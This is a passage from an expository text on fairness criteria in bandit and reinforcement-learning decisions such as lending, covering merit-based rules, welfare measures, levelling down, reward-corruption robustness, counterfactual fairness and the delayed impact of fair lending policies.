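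This link distinguishes problems that a fair learner can solve efficiently from those it can't. If the chance of repayment is a weighted sum of d features, the number of rounds a fair learner needs grows only polynomially with d. If instead an applicant repays exactly when several hidden conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, an ordinary algorithm can start by assuming that every feature is necessary, then rule out any feature that a successful borrower lacked. Its regret is at most on the order of k²d, or 80 for two groups and 20 features. But it refuses some qualified people while learning, which breaks the merit rule. For a fair learner, the number of rounds with substantial regret can grow exponentially with d, because with 20 features there are sequences of 2²⁰ − 1 files, over a million, on which a KWIK learner has to output "I don't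 know" every time.

Sometimes the organisation that wants fair choices doesn't make them. A peer-to-peer lending site such as Prosper can't tell its users whom to fund, but it could pay them to choose fairly. Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, calculate how much the site would have to pay over T rounds, with k groups of borrowers, when lenders care only about their next loan. If the site sees everything the lenders see, total payments of about √(k³T) are enough to make every round fair. If it sees only which groups got the loans, and there are three or more groups, the payments must grow in proportion to T. Much of this expense comes from requiring fairness in every round, because allowing about k² unfair rounds, a number that barely grows with T, reduces the total to about √(k³T).

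### When a choice changes the next one

In a Markov decision process, the immediate reward is a poor measure of merit. For the applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, refusal had the higher immediate reward but approval had the higher return. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in a paper called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* like Reuel and Ma's later survey, therefore judge an action by Q\*(s, a). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and state, their rule requires that

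if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s)

A learner that follows the rule now needs exponential time even in a very simple case with n states in a row. In each state, the learner can step right to the next state or go left, back to the start. The reward is 0.5 in every state except the last, where it may be either 0.5 or 1.

The learner can't know what the last state pays until it reaches it. If it pays 0.5, all actions are equally good, and the rule requires the learner to choose left and right with equal probability. A fair learner must therefore choose this way at every step until it reaches the last state, which requires n − 1 moves to the right in a row. That takes 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average. With 20 states this is 1,048,574 steps, or almost 2,900 years at one decision a day. An unrestricted learner could reach the last state in 19 steps. If there are k actions and only one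 leads onward, the time grows as kⁿ.

One could loosen the rule by letting the probability of choosing a worse action exceed that of choosing a better one by up to α. Jabbari and colleagues call this approximate-choice fairness and show that the number of steps needed to learn still grows exponentially with the number of states, because a learner whose choices are only slightly biased toward the right action rarely picks it 19 times in a row. For two actions, 20 states and α = 0.1, their lower bound falls from the order of a million steps to the order of 27,000, but still multiplies by 1.67 with each added state.

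Approximate-action fairness is the relaxation that helps. It relaxes the requirement on the values of actions instead of the probabilities of choosing them. The learner must not favour an action over one whose return is more than α higher, but it may choose freely between actions whose returns are within α of each other. In the row of states where every reward is 0.5, it may now always move right instead of choosing at random.

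Their algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, takes random sequences of actions from each unfamiliar state until it has good estimates of the rewards, the transitions and every action's long-term value there. In familiar states, it discards the actions that look clearly worse than the best and uses the rest either to head for unfamiliar states or to collect reward, depending on how likely it is to reach an unfamiliar one soon. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states.

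But it is still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm satisfying this version can avoid this. Long-term value depends on roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps, and each extra step multiplies the number of possible action sequences by k, the number of actions. With two actions, this factor is 2¹⁰, about 1,000, for a lender with γ = 0.9, and 2¹⁰⁰ for one who gives the distant future more weight, with γ = 0.99.

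The polynomial bound for Fair-E³ is also too large to be practical. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, it exceeds 10²⁷ steps, even without its constants and logarithms. Jabbari and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the bound, and the true requirement could be far smaller, but the theorem gives a lender no useful guarantee.

The relaxation also weakens the protection. If α is 0.05 and one group's applicants are better by 0.04, a firm may hire only from the other group indefinitely. Even the exact rule permits what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". A firm can always choose group A when A's candidate is better and toss a coin when B's is better. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs. The merit rule is thus a fairly weak form of fairness, even though it requires exponential learning time.

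### What similar treatment costs

Similar treatment requires the lender's approval chances to rise gradually with applicants' scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and approving someone with score x earns x − 0.5 on average. Without the rule, the lender approves everyone above 0.5. With L = 2, the best permitted policy approves with probability 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, so an applicant at 0.45 has a 40% chance of approval and one at 0.55 has a 60% chance.

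In this case the average loss per applicant is 1/(24L²) for L of 1 or more. An unrestricted lender earns 0.125 per applicant. The loss is a third of that when L = 1, about 8% when L = 2 and about 2% when L = 4. Xue and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss is of order 1/L² once L is large enough. The policy needs to randomise only within 1/L of the cut-off, where mistakes matter little because the two actions are nearly equally good.

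Learning the best policy that the fairness rule permits can be much harder than learning a cut-off. Without the rule, a lender only needs to know whether each applicant is above the cut-off, but under the rule it also needs to know what share of applicants are of each kind. Suppose strong applicants earn the lender 0.1 on average, weak ones lose it 0.05, and the rule lets their approval chances differ by at most 30 percentage points. If nine in ten applicants are strong, the best policy approves all of them and 70% of the weak ones. If only one in ten is strong, the best policy approves 30% of the strong applicants and none of the weak ones.

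A strong applicant's chance of approval therefore drops from 100% to 30% only because of who else applies. The 70% approval rate for weak applicants also breaks the merit rule if the lender applies it to the actions "approve" and "refuse". Refusing a weak applicant has the higher reward, so the rule would allow an approval rate of at most 50%. A lender who followed both rules would approve 80% of strong applicants and 50% of weak ones, and its average gain per applicant would fall from about 0.087 to 0.070.

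With many features, the lender has to learn this balance separately all along the boundary between the two actions. For two actions and d features, with rewards that depend linearly on the features, Xue and colleagues show that the best achievable regret goes from about √T to about

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is 4 or more

With three or fewer features, the rate stays at √T, ignoring logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 100, while the second term is about 460 with four features and about 4,000 with eleven. The upper bound holds for a range of distance measures, and Xue and colleagues prove the matching lower bound for the one that adds up the differences feature by feature. Their regret compares the learner with the best policy that obeys the rule, so it excludes the permanent loss of order 1/L².

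Their algorithms obey the rule from the start, first by giving everyone the same 50% chance of each action and later by using policies built to satisfy it. In most of their simulations, regret grew at about √T even with four features, because the designs were symmetric and the best policy gave each action a 50% chance everywhere on the boundary. When they built a case in which the best probabilities varied along the boundary, regret grew as about T^0.65, close to the predicted T^0.67.

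They also tested the method on two real datasets, predicting high incomes in one and employment in the other, after compressing each person's features to three numbers. Loosening the rule from L = 0.25 to L = 4 raised accuracy over 32,768 rounds from 74.3% to 76.8% on the income data and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the employment data. The stricter rule therefore lowered accuracy only modestly, but three is also the largest number of features for which the theory predicts no extra loss during learning.

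### When someone fakes the rewards

The merit rule relies on the rewards the learner sees, and on a commercial platform people have reasons to manipulate them. A seller can buy good ratings or leave bad ones for a competitor. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how such manipulation affects fairness as well as profit.

They start with a demanding version of the merit rule, which they call uniform fairness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must hold in every round for every context that could occur, even those that never do. Otherwise a platform could look fair when common types of visitor arrive but treat sellers badly when rare types do.

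Their algorithm for linear rewards explores at random for a short time, then uses the results to rule out options that are clearly worse for the current visitor. It links any two remaining options whose estimates differ by less than a threshold, which shrinks roughly as √(log T / t). It then chooses with equal probability among the best option and those linked to it, directly or through other options.

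The regret grows as log²T, whereas an unrestricted learner can achieve log T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 85 instead of 9. The extra factor comes from near-ties. In round t, the share of visitors for whom the learner can't yet tell which of two options is better is proportional to the threshold, and so is the loss from choosing between the options with equal probability for such a visitor. The product of the two is a loss of about (log T)/t, which adds up to log²T over all rounds. Zhang and Wang prove that no uniformly fair learner can do better in general.

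This is far below the regret in Joseph and colleagues' theorem, which covers the worst case. The lower regret depends on assuming that the number of options is fixed, near-ties are rare, and each option is clearly the best for a reasonable share of visitors.

Suppose an attacker can change the observed rewards by a total of at most C. If two sellers are equally good for a certain kind of visitor and the attacker corrupts a few of one seller's early results, a chaining algorithm may drop that seller and send all such visitors to the other. For the version of their algorithm that handles curved reward functions, Zhang and Wang prove that a budget C growing only as a power of log T can produce a number of unfair decisions proportional to T, while regret stays at the same order as before. Because the sellers are equally good, the platform loses nothing on those visitors and could not detect the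 problem by watching its revenue. Other attacks with similarly small budgets cause both lasting unfairness and large losses.

The defence is to demand stronger evidence. The robust algorithm for linear rewards explores for longer, by an amount proportional to C, and adds a term proportional to C/t to its threshold, so that faked results alone can't separate two options. It keeps the fairness guarantee with regret of the order log²T + C, which is the best possible. However, the platform must know C or a safe upper limit on it, and attackers don't disclose C.

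In simulations, Zhang and Wang counted a decision as unfair if one option was more likely to be chosen than another that was at least as good for that visitor. With ten options and 5,000 rounds of uncorrupted rewards, the fair algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than standard learners, with regret on a similar scale. They then gave an attacker a budget of 200 and let it target five of the ten options over 10,000 rounds. The fair algorithm without the defence did badly on both measures, while the robust one had markedly lower regret and fewer unfair decisions. They saw similar patterns in a test that used the chemical profiles of 6,497 real wines and invented profits for three competing wine agents. These counts cover only the visitors who appeared, so they don't fully test guarantees of uniform fairness.

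### Biased measures of merit

Discrimination can distort every record, unlike an attacker with a small budget. Suppose two groups are equally likely to repay, at 85%, but staff overlook late payments in one group and record them as defaults in the other, so the second group's recorded rate is 80%. The chaining algorithm treats the groups equally until their confidence intervals separate, which takes about 22,000 loans to each group with δ = 0.01. It then permanently stops lending to the second group. The guarantee still holds for the recorded rewards, but collecting more data with the same bias strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong conclusion.

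A known limit on the recording error allows a partial remedy. A lender who knows that recorded rates may be off by up to five points can widen every interval by five points in each direction, much as the robust algorithm raises its threshold. The two groups then stay linked and keep equal chances. However, the lender also can't act on real differences unless the recorded gap exceeds ten points.

Such corrections don't help when the records are accurate but the outcomes reflect earlier injustice. People who have had to pay higher interest rates for years may really be less able to repay. Kannan and colleagues concede that the merit rule "does not address inequities 'outside the model'". If one group has lower expected rewards in every context, perhaps for historical reasons, the rule allows a learner with no further information to favour the other group.

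The rule has two benefits. First, each group has its own function from files to expected rewards, so a learner can discover that the same test score means different things in different groups. This corrects for a biased feature, as long as the outcome is sound. Second, according to Jabbari and colleagues, even their relaxed rule forces a firm to learn about every population with statistical confidence, whereas firms now know much less about applicants from under-represented groups. The rule thus blocks discrimination that comes from having too little data, but it doesn't correct for data that are plentiful and wrong.

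The word "merit" can also mislead, because in all these theorems it means expected reward to the decision maker. Whoever defines the reward therefore decides who counts as deserving. For example, if a lender earns more from borrowers who pay late and incur fees, those borrowers have more merit than punctual ones, and the rule forbids favouring the punctual borrowers.

Similar treatment has the same weakness if the distance between applicants is based on biased features. A minimum share is less exposed because it doesn't use rewards, so biased records can't push a group below its guaranteed fraction. But someone has to justify the fraction, and the guarantee covers only how often the lender chooses a group, not what the group's members gain, which rules on returns and welfare address.

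## Fairness in what people receive

A lender can also judge a policy by what it does for the people it affects. Under the merit rule, the reward that counts is the lender's own. Here it is a benefit to borrowers, such as extra income, and J_A(π) and J_B(π) are the average expected returns of people in groups A and B under policy π. Suppose the lender has three policies to choose from:

| | X | Y | Z |
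|---|---|---|---|
| Return to group A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Return to group B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Lower of the two returns | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| Gini welfare, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Gap | 8 | 1 | 0 |

A lender who maximises the sum chooses X, which gives group B a fifth of what group A gets.

Return parity requires equal expected returns, J_A(π) = J_B(π), and only Z achieves that. With a tolerance ε, the constraint function is g(π) = |J_A(π) − J_B(π)| − ε.

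A lender who cares most about the worse-off group chooses Y, where the lower return is 5. The lender could instead set a fixed floor for each group's return and maximise the sum of the returns among the options that meet it. A floor of 3 rules out X, so the lender again chooses Y, but a floor of 2 allows X.

Nash welfare is the product of the returns. Adding 1 to a return of 2 raises the product by half, while adding 1 to a return of 10 raises it by only a tenth, so gains to people who have little count for more. A single return of zero makes the product zero. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) use the product in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* to stop a system from ignoring any one user. The ranking of policies stays the same if the lender measures one group's returns in different units, but it depends on where zero is. If each group already had an income of 10 and the lender counted it as part of the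 return, X and Y would tie at 240. With any higher starting income, X would win.

Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + …, with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

With two groups and weights that add up to 1, Y scores higher if the weight on the worse-off group is above 4/7, and X scores higher if that weight is between 1/2 and 4/7. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, favour this measure because it has three properties. It rises when somebody gains and nobody loses (efficiency), it ignores who holds which return (impartiality), and it rises when some return moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them (equity).

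### Levelling down

Return parity lacks the first of these properties. A lender who switches from Y to Z closes a gap of 1, but group A loses 2 and group B loses 1. This is levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. A switch from X to Z is not levelling down, because group B gains 2. So whether a lender levels down by adopting Z depends on its previous policy.

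A small tolerance doesn't prevent this. If the lender allows a gap of 0.5 and may choose a policy at random, its best option is to use Y half the time and Z the other half. That gives the groups 5 and 4.5, so both are still worse off than under Y.

The lender could add a rule that no group may get less than under the baseline policy. If Y is the baseline, the rule excludes Z. If the baseline gives each group 3, the rule allows Z, and a lender held to strict equality must still reject Y. Gini and Nash measures avoid this problem because Y gives both groups more than Z does.

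### Luck and history

Suppose one policy gives the two groups returns of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between them, each group's expected return is 5, which satisfies return parity. But one group gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected value of the lower return is 0, even though the lower of the two expected returns is 5.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying the welfare function to expected returns, which would make the coin toss acceptable. That seems reasonable if the lender tosses again every week, but much less so if it tosses once and keeps the result for ten years. However, they train their method on the average welfare of the returns people actually get. For Gini welfare, this is a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, their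 stated goal.

Fair choices can also depend on what people have already received. In an example from the 2025 paper, two groups have received 10 and 0, and the last decision will add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off group and 0.2 for the other. If only the last decision counts, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 5. If earlier amounts also count, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first option is better.

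A designer can let a learner take this into account by adding each group's running total to the state. But a lender who uses these totals may treat two applicants with identical files differently because of what their groups received earlier, which conflicts with similar treatment.

### Training for a criterion

The most direct approach is to maximise the total return subject to a limit on the gap, using a weight that changes during training. In the example, a limit of 1 leads to Y.

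Many designers instead modify a policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. A popular version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), restricts how much each update can change the probability of an action. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) compared several ways to add a fairness limit. One reduces the reward by any excess over the allowed gap, another changes only the policy gradient, and a third uses an algorithm built for constrained problems.

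La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, put a penalty into the training objective and call the result Fair-PPO. The penalty is

λ × ( α·|Ḡ_A − Ḡ_B| + β·|V̄_A − V̄_B| )

Ḡ is a group's average total reward in the last episode, and V̄ is the average future reward that the learner predicts for that group. The first term responds to gaps that have already occurred, and the second responds to predicted gaps. The paper calls equal average reward "demographic parity", although this measure compares rewards, not approval rates.

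A penalty on the gap can cause levelling down. If the lender maximises the sum minus λ times the gap, it chooses X when λ is below 1/7, Y when λ is between 1/7 and 3, and Z when λ is above 3.

The experiments show signs of this. In an earlier paper with the same title, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two teams grow and eat berries of different colours. Half of each team could move every turn and the other half only every second turn. They trained each policy for 1,000 games of 3,000 steps, tried 25 combinations of α and β, and tested the results on 1,000 new games. The best settings cut the gap between fast and slow agents by 50–60% compared with ordinary PPO. But in the fairest setting, fast agents lost 56% of their reward and slow agents 53%.

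La Malfa and colleagues describe these losses as comparable sacrifices by both groups. But the slow agents, whom the penalty was supposed to help, ended up with less than half of what they had before. The gap could have narrowed mostly because everyone had less. If fast agents had earned 100 and slow ones 60, these losses would leave them with 44 and about 28. The gap would shrink by 60%, but slow agents' earnings would rise only from 60% to 64% of what fast agents earn.

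The 2026 paper adds a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some of whom need help to move around. Three learning programs assign escorts, send patients to wards and move doctors between wards. After 2,000 simulated days of training, La Malfa and colleagues tested each method on 500 more:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap | Wait for an escort (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
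| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Ordinary PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 | 4.01 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 4.51 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 4.54 |

SOTO and FEN are earlier methods for fair learning with several agents. The setting with the smallest gap would rank first in the table if policies were judged by the gap alone, but it treated 35% fewer patients than ordinary PPO, and patients with impairments waited slightly longer for an escort. Patients who need care would probably prefer the hospital that treats 240 people a day.

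The penalty may not be the only cause of the drop in patients treated. In a second comparison, which measured gaps among patients of the same priority, ordinary PPO also treated only about 64 a day. Fair-PPO treated about as many and reduced the sum of the three gaps by roughly 4%, from 18.72 to 18.02, though the gap for medium-priority patients rose slightly.

Training on a welfare function avoids rewarding equally bad outcomes, but it doesn't always produce fair ones. Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that gathers four crops on a 10 × 10 grid, where fairness means gathering some of each. Ordinary PPO collected 700 in total, nearly all from one crop, and 0.01 from the least-gathered crop. PPO trained on Gini welfare collected 52 from the least-gathered crop and 483 in total, 31% less than ordinary PPO. But when they trained two other standard algorithms on the same welfare function,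 the least-gathered crop stayed at 0.05 or less.

Their main proposal is to adjust a finished policy's choices while it runs, without changing the policy itself. A second network, trained on records of the policy's behaviour with some random actions mixed in, estimates how much each action would add to welfare given the totals so far. The system multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with this estimate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If two actions start at 50% each, and one gets a factor of 2.72 while the other gets a factor of 1, the first action's probability rises to 73%.

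In a simulation of two endangered species, this method protected the scarcer one best. In the crop test, adjusted PPO collected more in total (804), but the figure for the least-gathered crop was still only 0.03. One likely reason is that the adjustment can do little for actions that the original policy almost never takes. The same factor raises a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.27%.

All these methods need the weights before training or deployment, and people may disagree about them. Siddique and colleagues (2025) train one network that takes the weights as an input, so users can choose them later. In the lending example, such a network would need to learn only X and Y, because no Gini weights favour Z.

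They tested three versions of the method on species conservation, resource gathering and advertising for seven products, against three existing methods for learning sets of policies. One measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. For X and Y, measured from zero, the hypervolume is 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, and adding Z leaves it unchanged. In resource gathering, the version with running totals and random choices reached 24.4 × 10⁵, compared with 17.5 × 10⁵ for the best existing method. In advertising, the corresponding scores were 10.62 × 10⁹ and 10.55 × 10⁹, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Hypervolume measures the range and quality of the available choices, not fairness, but the new methods also had the highest Gini scores in all three tests.

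Learning can reduce welfare more when people express only preferences. Ahmed and Ghasemi study a system that shows two options at a time and learns which one each user prefers, for example to choose a restaurant's discounted dish of the week. They define an option's value to a user as twice the probability that it beats the user's favourite. To measure that value, the system has to offer the favourite, and this may reduce Nash welfare to zero because the favourite may be worthless to everyone else.

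They prove that, in the worst case, regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) times the cube root of the number of options or users, whichever is smaller. With eight options, eight users and 10,000 rounds, that is about 930, ignoring constants. For a single user, good algorithms have regret of order log T, or about 9.

### If the attribute had been different

A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Removing the attribute from the person's file doesn't ensure this, because the attribute may have affected their credit score, and earlier decisions based on that score may have affected the rest of the file.

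Fair-PPO includes a version of this criterion for returns rather than decisions. It requires each agent's expected return to stay the same when everyone's attribute is flipped. In the berry game, La Malfa and colleagues could run both worlds, one with no slow agents and one with only slow agents, from identical starting positions. The setting with the smallest difference between the worlds, 0.25, reduced agents' rewards by about 40%. Another setting raised rewards by 5% for fast agents and 18% for slow ones, but left a difference of 0.41.

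A lender can't observe what a borrower's file would look like if the borrower belonged to another group, so it has to estimate this from its records. It can do so by preprocessing the data before running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on them. Suppose credit scores average 600 in group A and 560 in group B, and a borrower in group B has a score of 580.

1. The borrower is 20 points above the group's average. Add those 20 points to the other group's average, which gives an estimated score of 620 had the borrower been in group A.
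2. Replace the score with the pair (620, 580). A borrower in group A with a score of 620 gets the same pair, so a policy that sees only the pair must treat the two alike.
3. Repeat for each later step. Suppose a loan usually raises scores by 30 points in group A and 10 in group B, and our borrower's score rises to 595. The expected score was 590, so the unexplained part is 5. The new pair is (620 + 30 + 5, 595), or (655, 595).
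4. Adjust the recorded rewards in the same way, and average the two versions using fixed shares, such as each group's share of the population.
5. Train on the pairs and the adjusted rewards.

The third step matters because the effects of the attribute build up. The two versions of the borrower start 40 points apart and are 60 points apart a year later. A lender that corrected only the first score would miss the extra 20 points.

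The method relies on strong causal assumptions. No hidden factor may influence both group membership and credit scores. If group B's members mostly live in a region where wages fell, the method would attribute the region's effect to the group. The unexplained part of a score must also carry over unchanged from one group to the other. If scores vary twice as much in group A, a borrower 20 points above average in group B might correspond to one 40 points above average in group A, and the method would then give a score of 620 instead of 640. The model of how scores change must be accurate, which requires records of each action in both groups. Finally, one borrower's loan must not affect another's score.

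The lender can check parts of the model, such as whether scores are equally spread out in both groups. But it never sees the same borrower in both groups, so it can't use its records to confirm the estimated score of 620. Some critics may also doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex while keeping everything else fixed.

Even if every assumption holds, the method equalises decisions but not results. Both versions of the borrower get the loan, but one ends the year with a score of 655 and the other with 595. To achieve return parity, the lender would have to do more for group B.

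### Who has a say

People may object to a decision that turned out well for them. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, retell the case of a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her ticket. They argue that fairness also requires giving everyone an equal say in the decision, whatever the outcome.

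The setting is a bandit in which each choice gives everyone a reward, though the amount differs from person to person, as when a town picks a project. With N people, each person controls 1/N of the probability and puts it on their favourite option. If two people prefer the first option and one prefers the second, the fair policy chooses the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. A policy that chooses each option half the time scores 5/6, because the first two people together control 2/3 of the probability but can place only 1/2 on their favourite, leaving 1/6 of the total unused.

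They prove that this rule can conflict with outcome-based criteria. In an example modelled on their proof, the first option gives one person a reward of 0.5, and the second gives two other people a reward of 1 each. Each person gets nothing from the other option.

| Aim | Chance of first option | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Equal voice | 1/3 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.5 |
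| Equal returns | 2/3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

No single policy achieves all three aims in this example. If a third option gave everyone a return of zero, always choosing it would also make returns perfectly equal. The theorem shows only that the aims conflict in some cases. When everyone has the same favourite, for instance, equal voice and the highest total lead to the same choice.

Nash welfare happens to give the same result as equal voice in this case, but not in another of their examples. One person gets 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, while another gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Nash welfare always chooses the second option, so the first person never gets their favourite. Equal voice alternates between the two, which raises the first person's return from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the second person's from 1 to 0.5.

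I think this is a serious objection to counting only favourites, since most people in the first person's place would happily give way. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself.

On average, the price was low in their simulations. They generated 7,776 cases with two to ten people and two to ten options, and scored the best policy for each aim from 0 to 1:

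| Aim | Equal voice | Equality of returns | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Smallest gaps | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Highest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gini welfare | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The equality scores look better than they should because they use squared gaps. If two people receive 0.6 and 0.3 when equal returns were possible, the score is still 0.91. In a test with 50 people's real rankings of four options, the policy with the highest total scored only 0.38 for equal voice, while the equal-voice policy's total was 10% lower.

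Equal voice suits decisions that people share, such as which project to fund. But if ten people apply for one loan, each presumably prefers their own approval, so the rule gives everyone a 10% chance regardless of how likely they are to repay.

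## Fairness now and fairness later

A lender can approve equal shares of two groups every year and still leave one of them further behind each time, because a loan changes the borrower's finances. Suppose repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the average change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in score is zero at p = 2/3. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying raises the score by 52.5 points on average, while a loan to someone with a 60% chance lowers it by 15. A lender that equalises approval rates by lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying therefore lowers their scores on average.

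### When equal approval rates lower scores

The score changes above come from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which started this line of research. Its argument depends on a mismatch between the lender's interests and the borrower's. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 4, the lender breaks even at p = 0.8, well above the borrower's 2/3. Suppose every 100 members of each group divide as follows:

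| Chance of repaying | Members of A | Members of B | Lender's average gain per loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 70 | −1 | −15 |

A lender who cares only about profit approves 80% of group A and 10% of group B. If it approves more of group B, starting with the strongest applicants, the group's average score change first rises and then falls:

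| Approval rate in B | Average change across all of B |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 30% | +6.75 |
| 40% | +5.25 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

Under demographic parity, the lender's approval rate depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If group B makes up less than a third of the population, the lender approves 80% of both groups, because its profit on group A outweighs its losses on group B. Group A then gains 42 points on average and group B loses 0.75, so the gap grows by about 43 points in one round even though the approval rates are equal. If group B makes up between a third and a half, the lender approves 30% of both groups. That is the best rate for group B, but it means refusing most of the strong applicants in group A.

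Equal opportunity is no safer here. If group B is 18% of the population, the lender approves about 85% of the group, because most of its future repayers are people with a 60% chance of repaying. The group's average score then falls by 1.4 points.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves that either criterion can raise, preserve or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and that neither is always better for the group. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the group if its creditworthy members already had the higher approval rate. A lender that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score as long as the lender's break-even point is at least as high as the borrower's. But a lender that lost only 1 on a default would break even at a 50% chance of repayment, and could profit from loans that lower its borrowers' scores on average.

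In simulations with the 2003 credit scores, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. At ten times, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it approves fewer people of either race, and equal rates require a smaller increase in approvals for Black applicants. Equal opportunity did not lower their average score in either case. The score distributions were real, but the simulations assumed that a score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after a default.

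The criteria work better if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group, because they push its approval rate back towards what accurate scores would justify. The paper also suggests targeting the outcome directly, by raising group B's average score as far as a limit on lost profit allows. In the example, the lender would also approve the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying, which would reduce profit by 10 per 100 members of group B.

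All this requires the lender to know how a loan changes a score. The model also covers only one round and assumes that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. Later researchers followed decisions over many rounds and looked for the causes of the gaps. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate delayed impact from later data and use the estimate as a reward for the learner.

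### Unfair decisions and unfair environments

A gap sometimes grows even when a lender treats everyone alike. In the earlier example of counterfactual fairness, a loan raised scores by 30 points in group A and only 10 in group B. If a lender gives one loan to each of two people with identical files, one from each group, the gap between their scores widens by 20 points.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, call an environment's dynamics fair if the protected attribute has no direct effect on the reward or on the next state. They measure the direct effect on the next state s′ by comparing the groups in the same state after the same action, then averaging over the states and actions that group B actually experiences:

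Σ ( E[s′ | A, s, a] − E[s′ | B, s, a] ) × Pr(s, a | B)

If 60% of group B's records are approvals and refusals don't change scores, the direct effect is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. Replacing s′ with the reward gives the direct effect on rewards.

This allows the lender to split a gap by source. Suppose group A's average reward in a round is 10 and group B's is 2. If members of group B kept their own files and decisions but received rewards on group A's terms, they would average 5. Then 3 of the 8 points come directly from the environment and 5 come from differences in files and decisions. The discounted sum of these parts over time is the gap in returns.

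The 5 points still reflect both disadvantages inherited from the past and the lender's own choices. But if the dynamics are fair and the groups start out equal, any later gap must come from the decisions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) instead divides the gap in expected "qualification gain" into the policy's direct impact, its delayed impact and a spurious effect.

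The diagnosis changes what a fair lender should do. In an unfair environment, the lender must treat the groups differently to equalize their long-term returns, for example by giving group B three loans for every one it gives group A. In a fair environment, different treatment is useful only until the inherited gap closes, and continuing it after that may open a new gap.

However, the estimate can hide unequal treatment or exaggerate it. An advantage for group A in some states may cancel out an equal disadvantage in others, giving a direct effect of zero. A "direct" effect is also just one that doesn't pass through anything recorded in the file, so if the lender doesn't record income, the effects of unequal incomes will look like unfairness in how the environment treats identical people.

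Deng and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation where a program sends resources to deal with incidents such as rat infestations in two communities. Across 64 experiments, the estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment treated the communities alike, and grew as one community's advantage over the other increased. A planner that used the measure achieved slightly lower returns than an ordinary one but had a much smaller gap in returns between the communities. Another planner, designed to equalize the communities' states, also narrowed the gap, but by making the better-off community worse off.

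### Remembering what people have received

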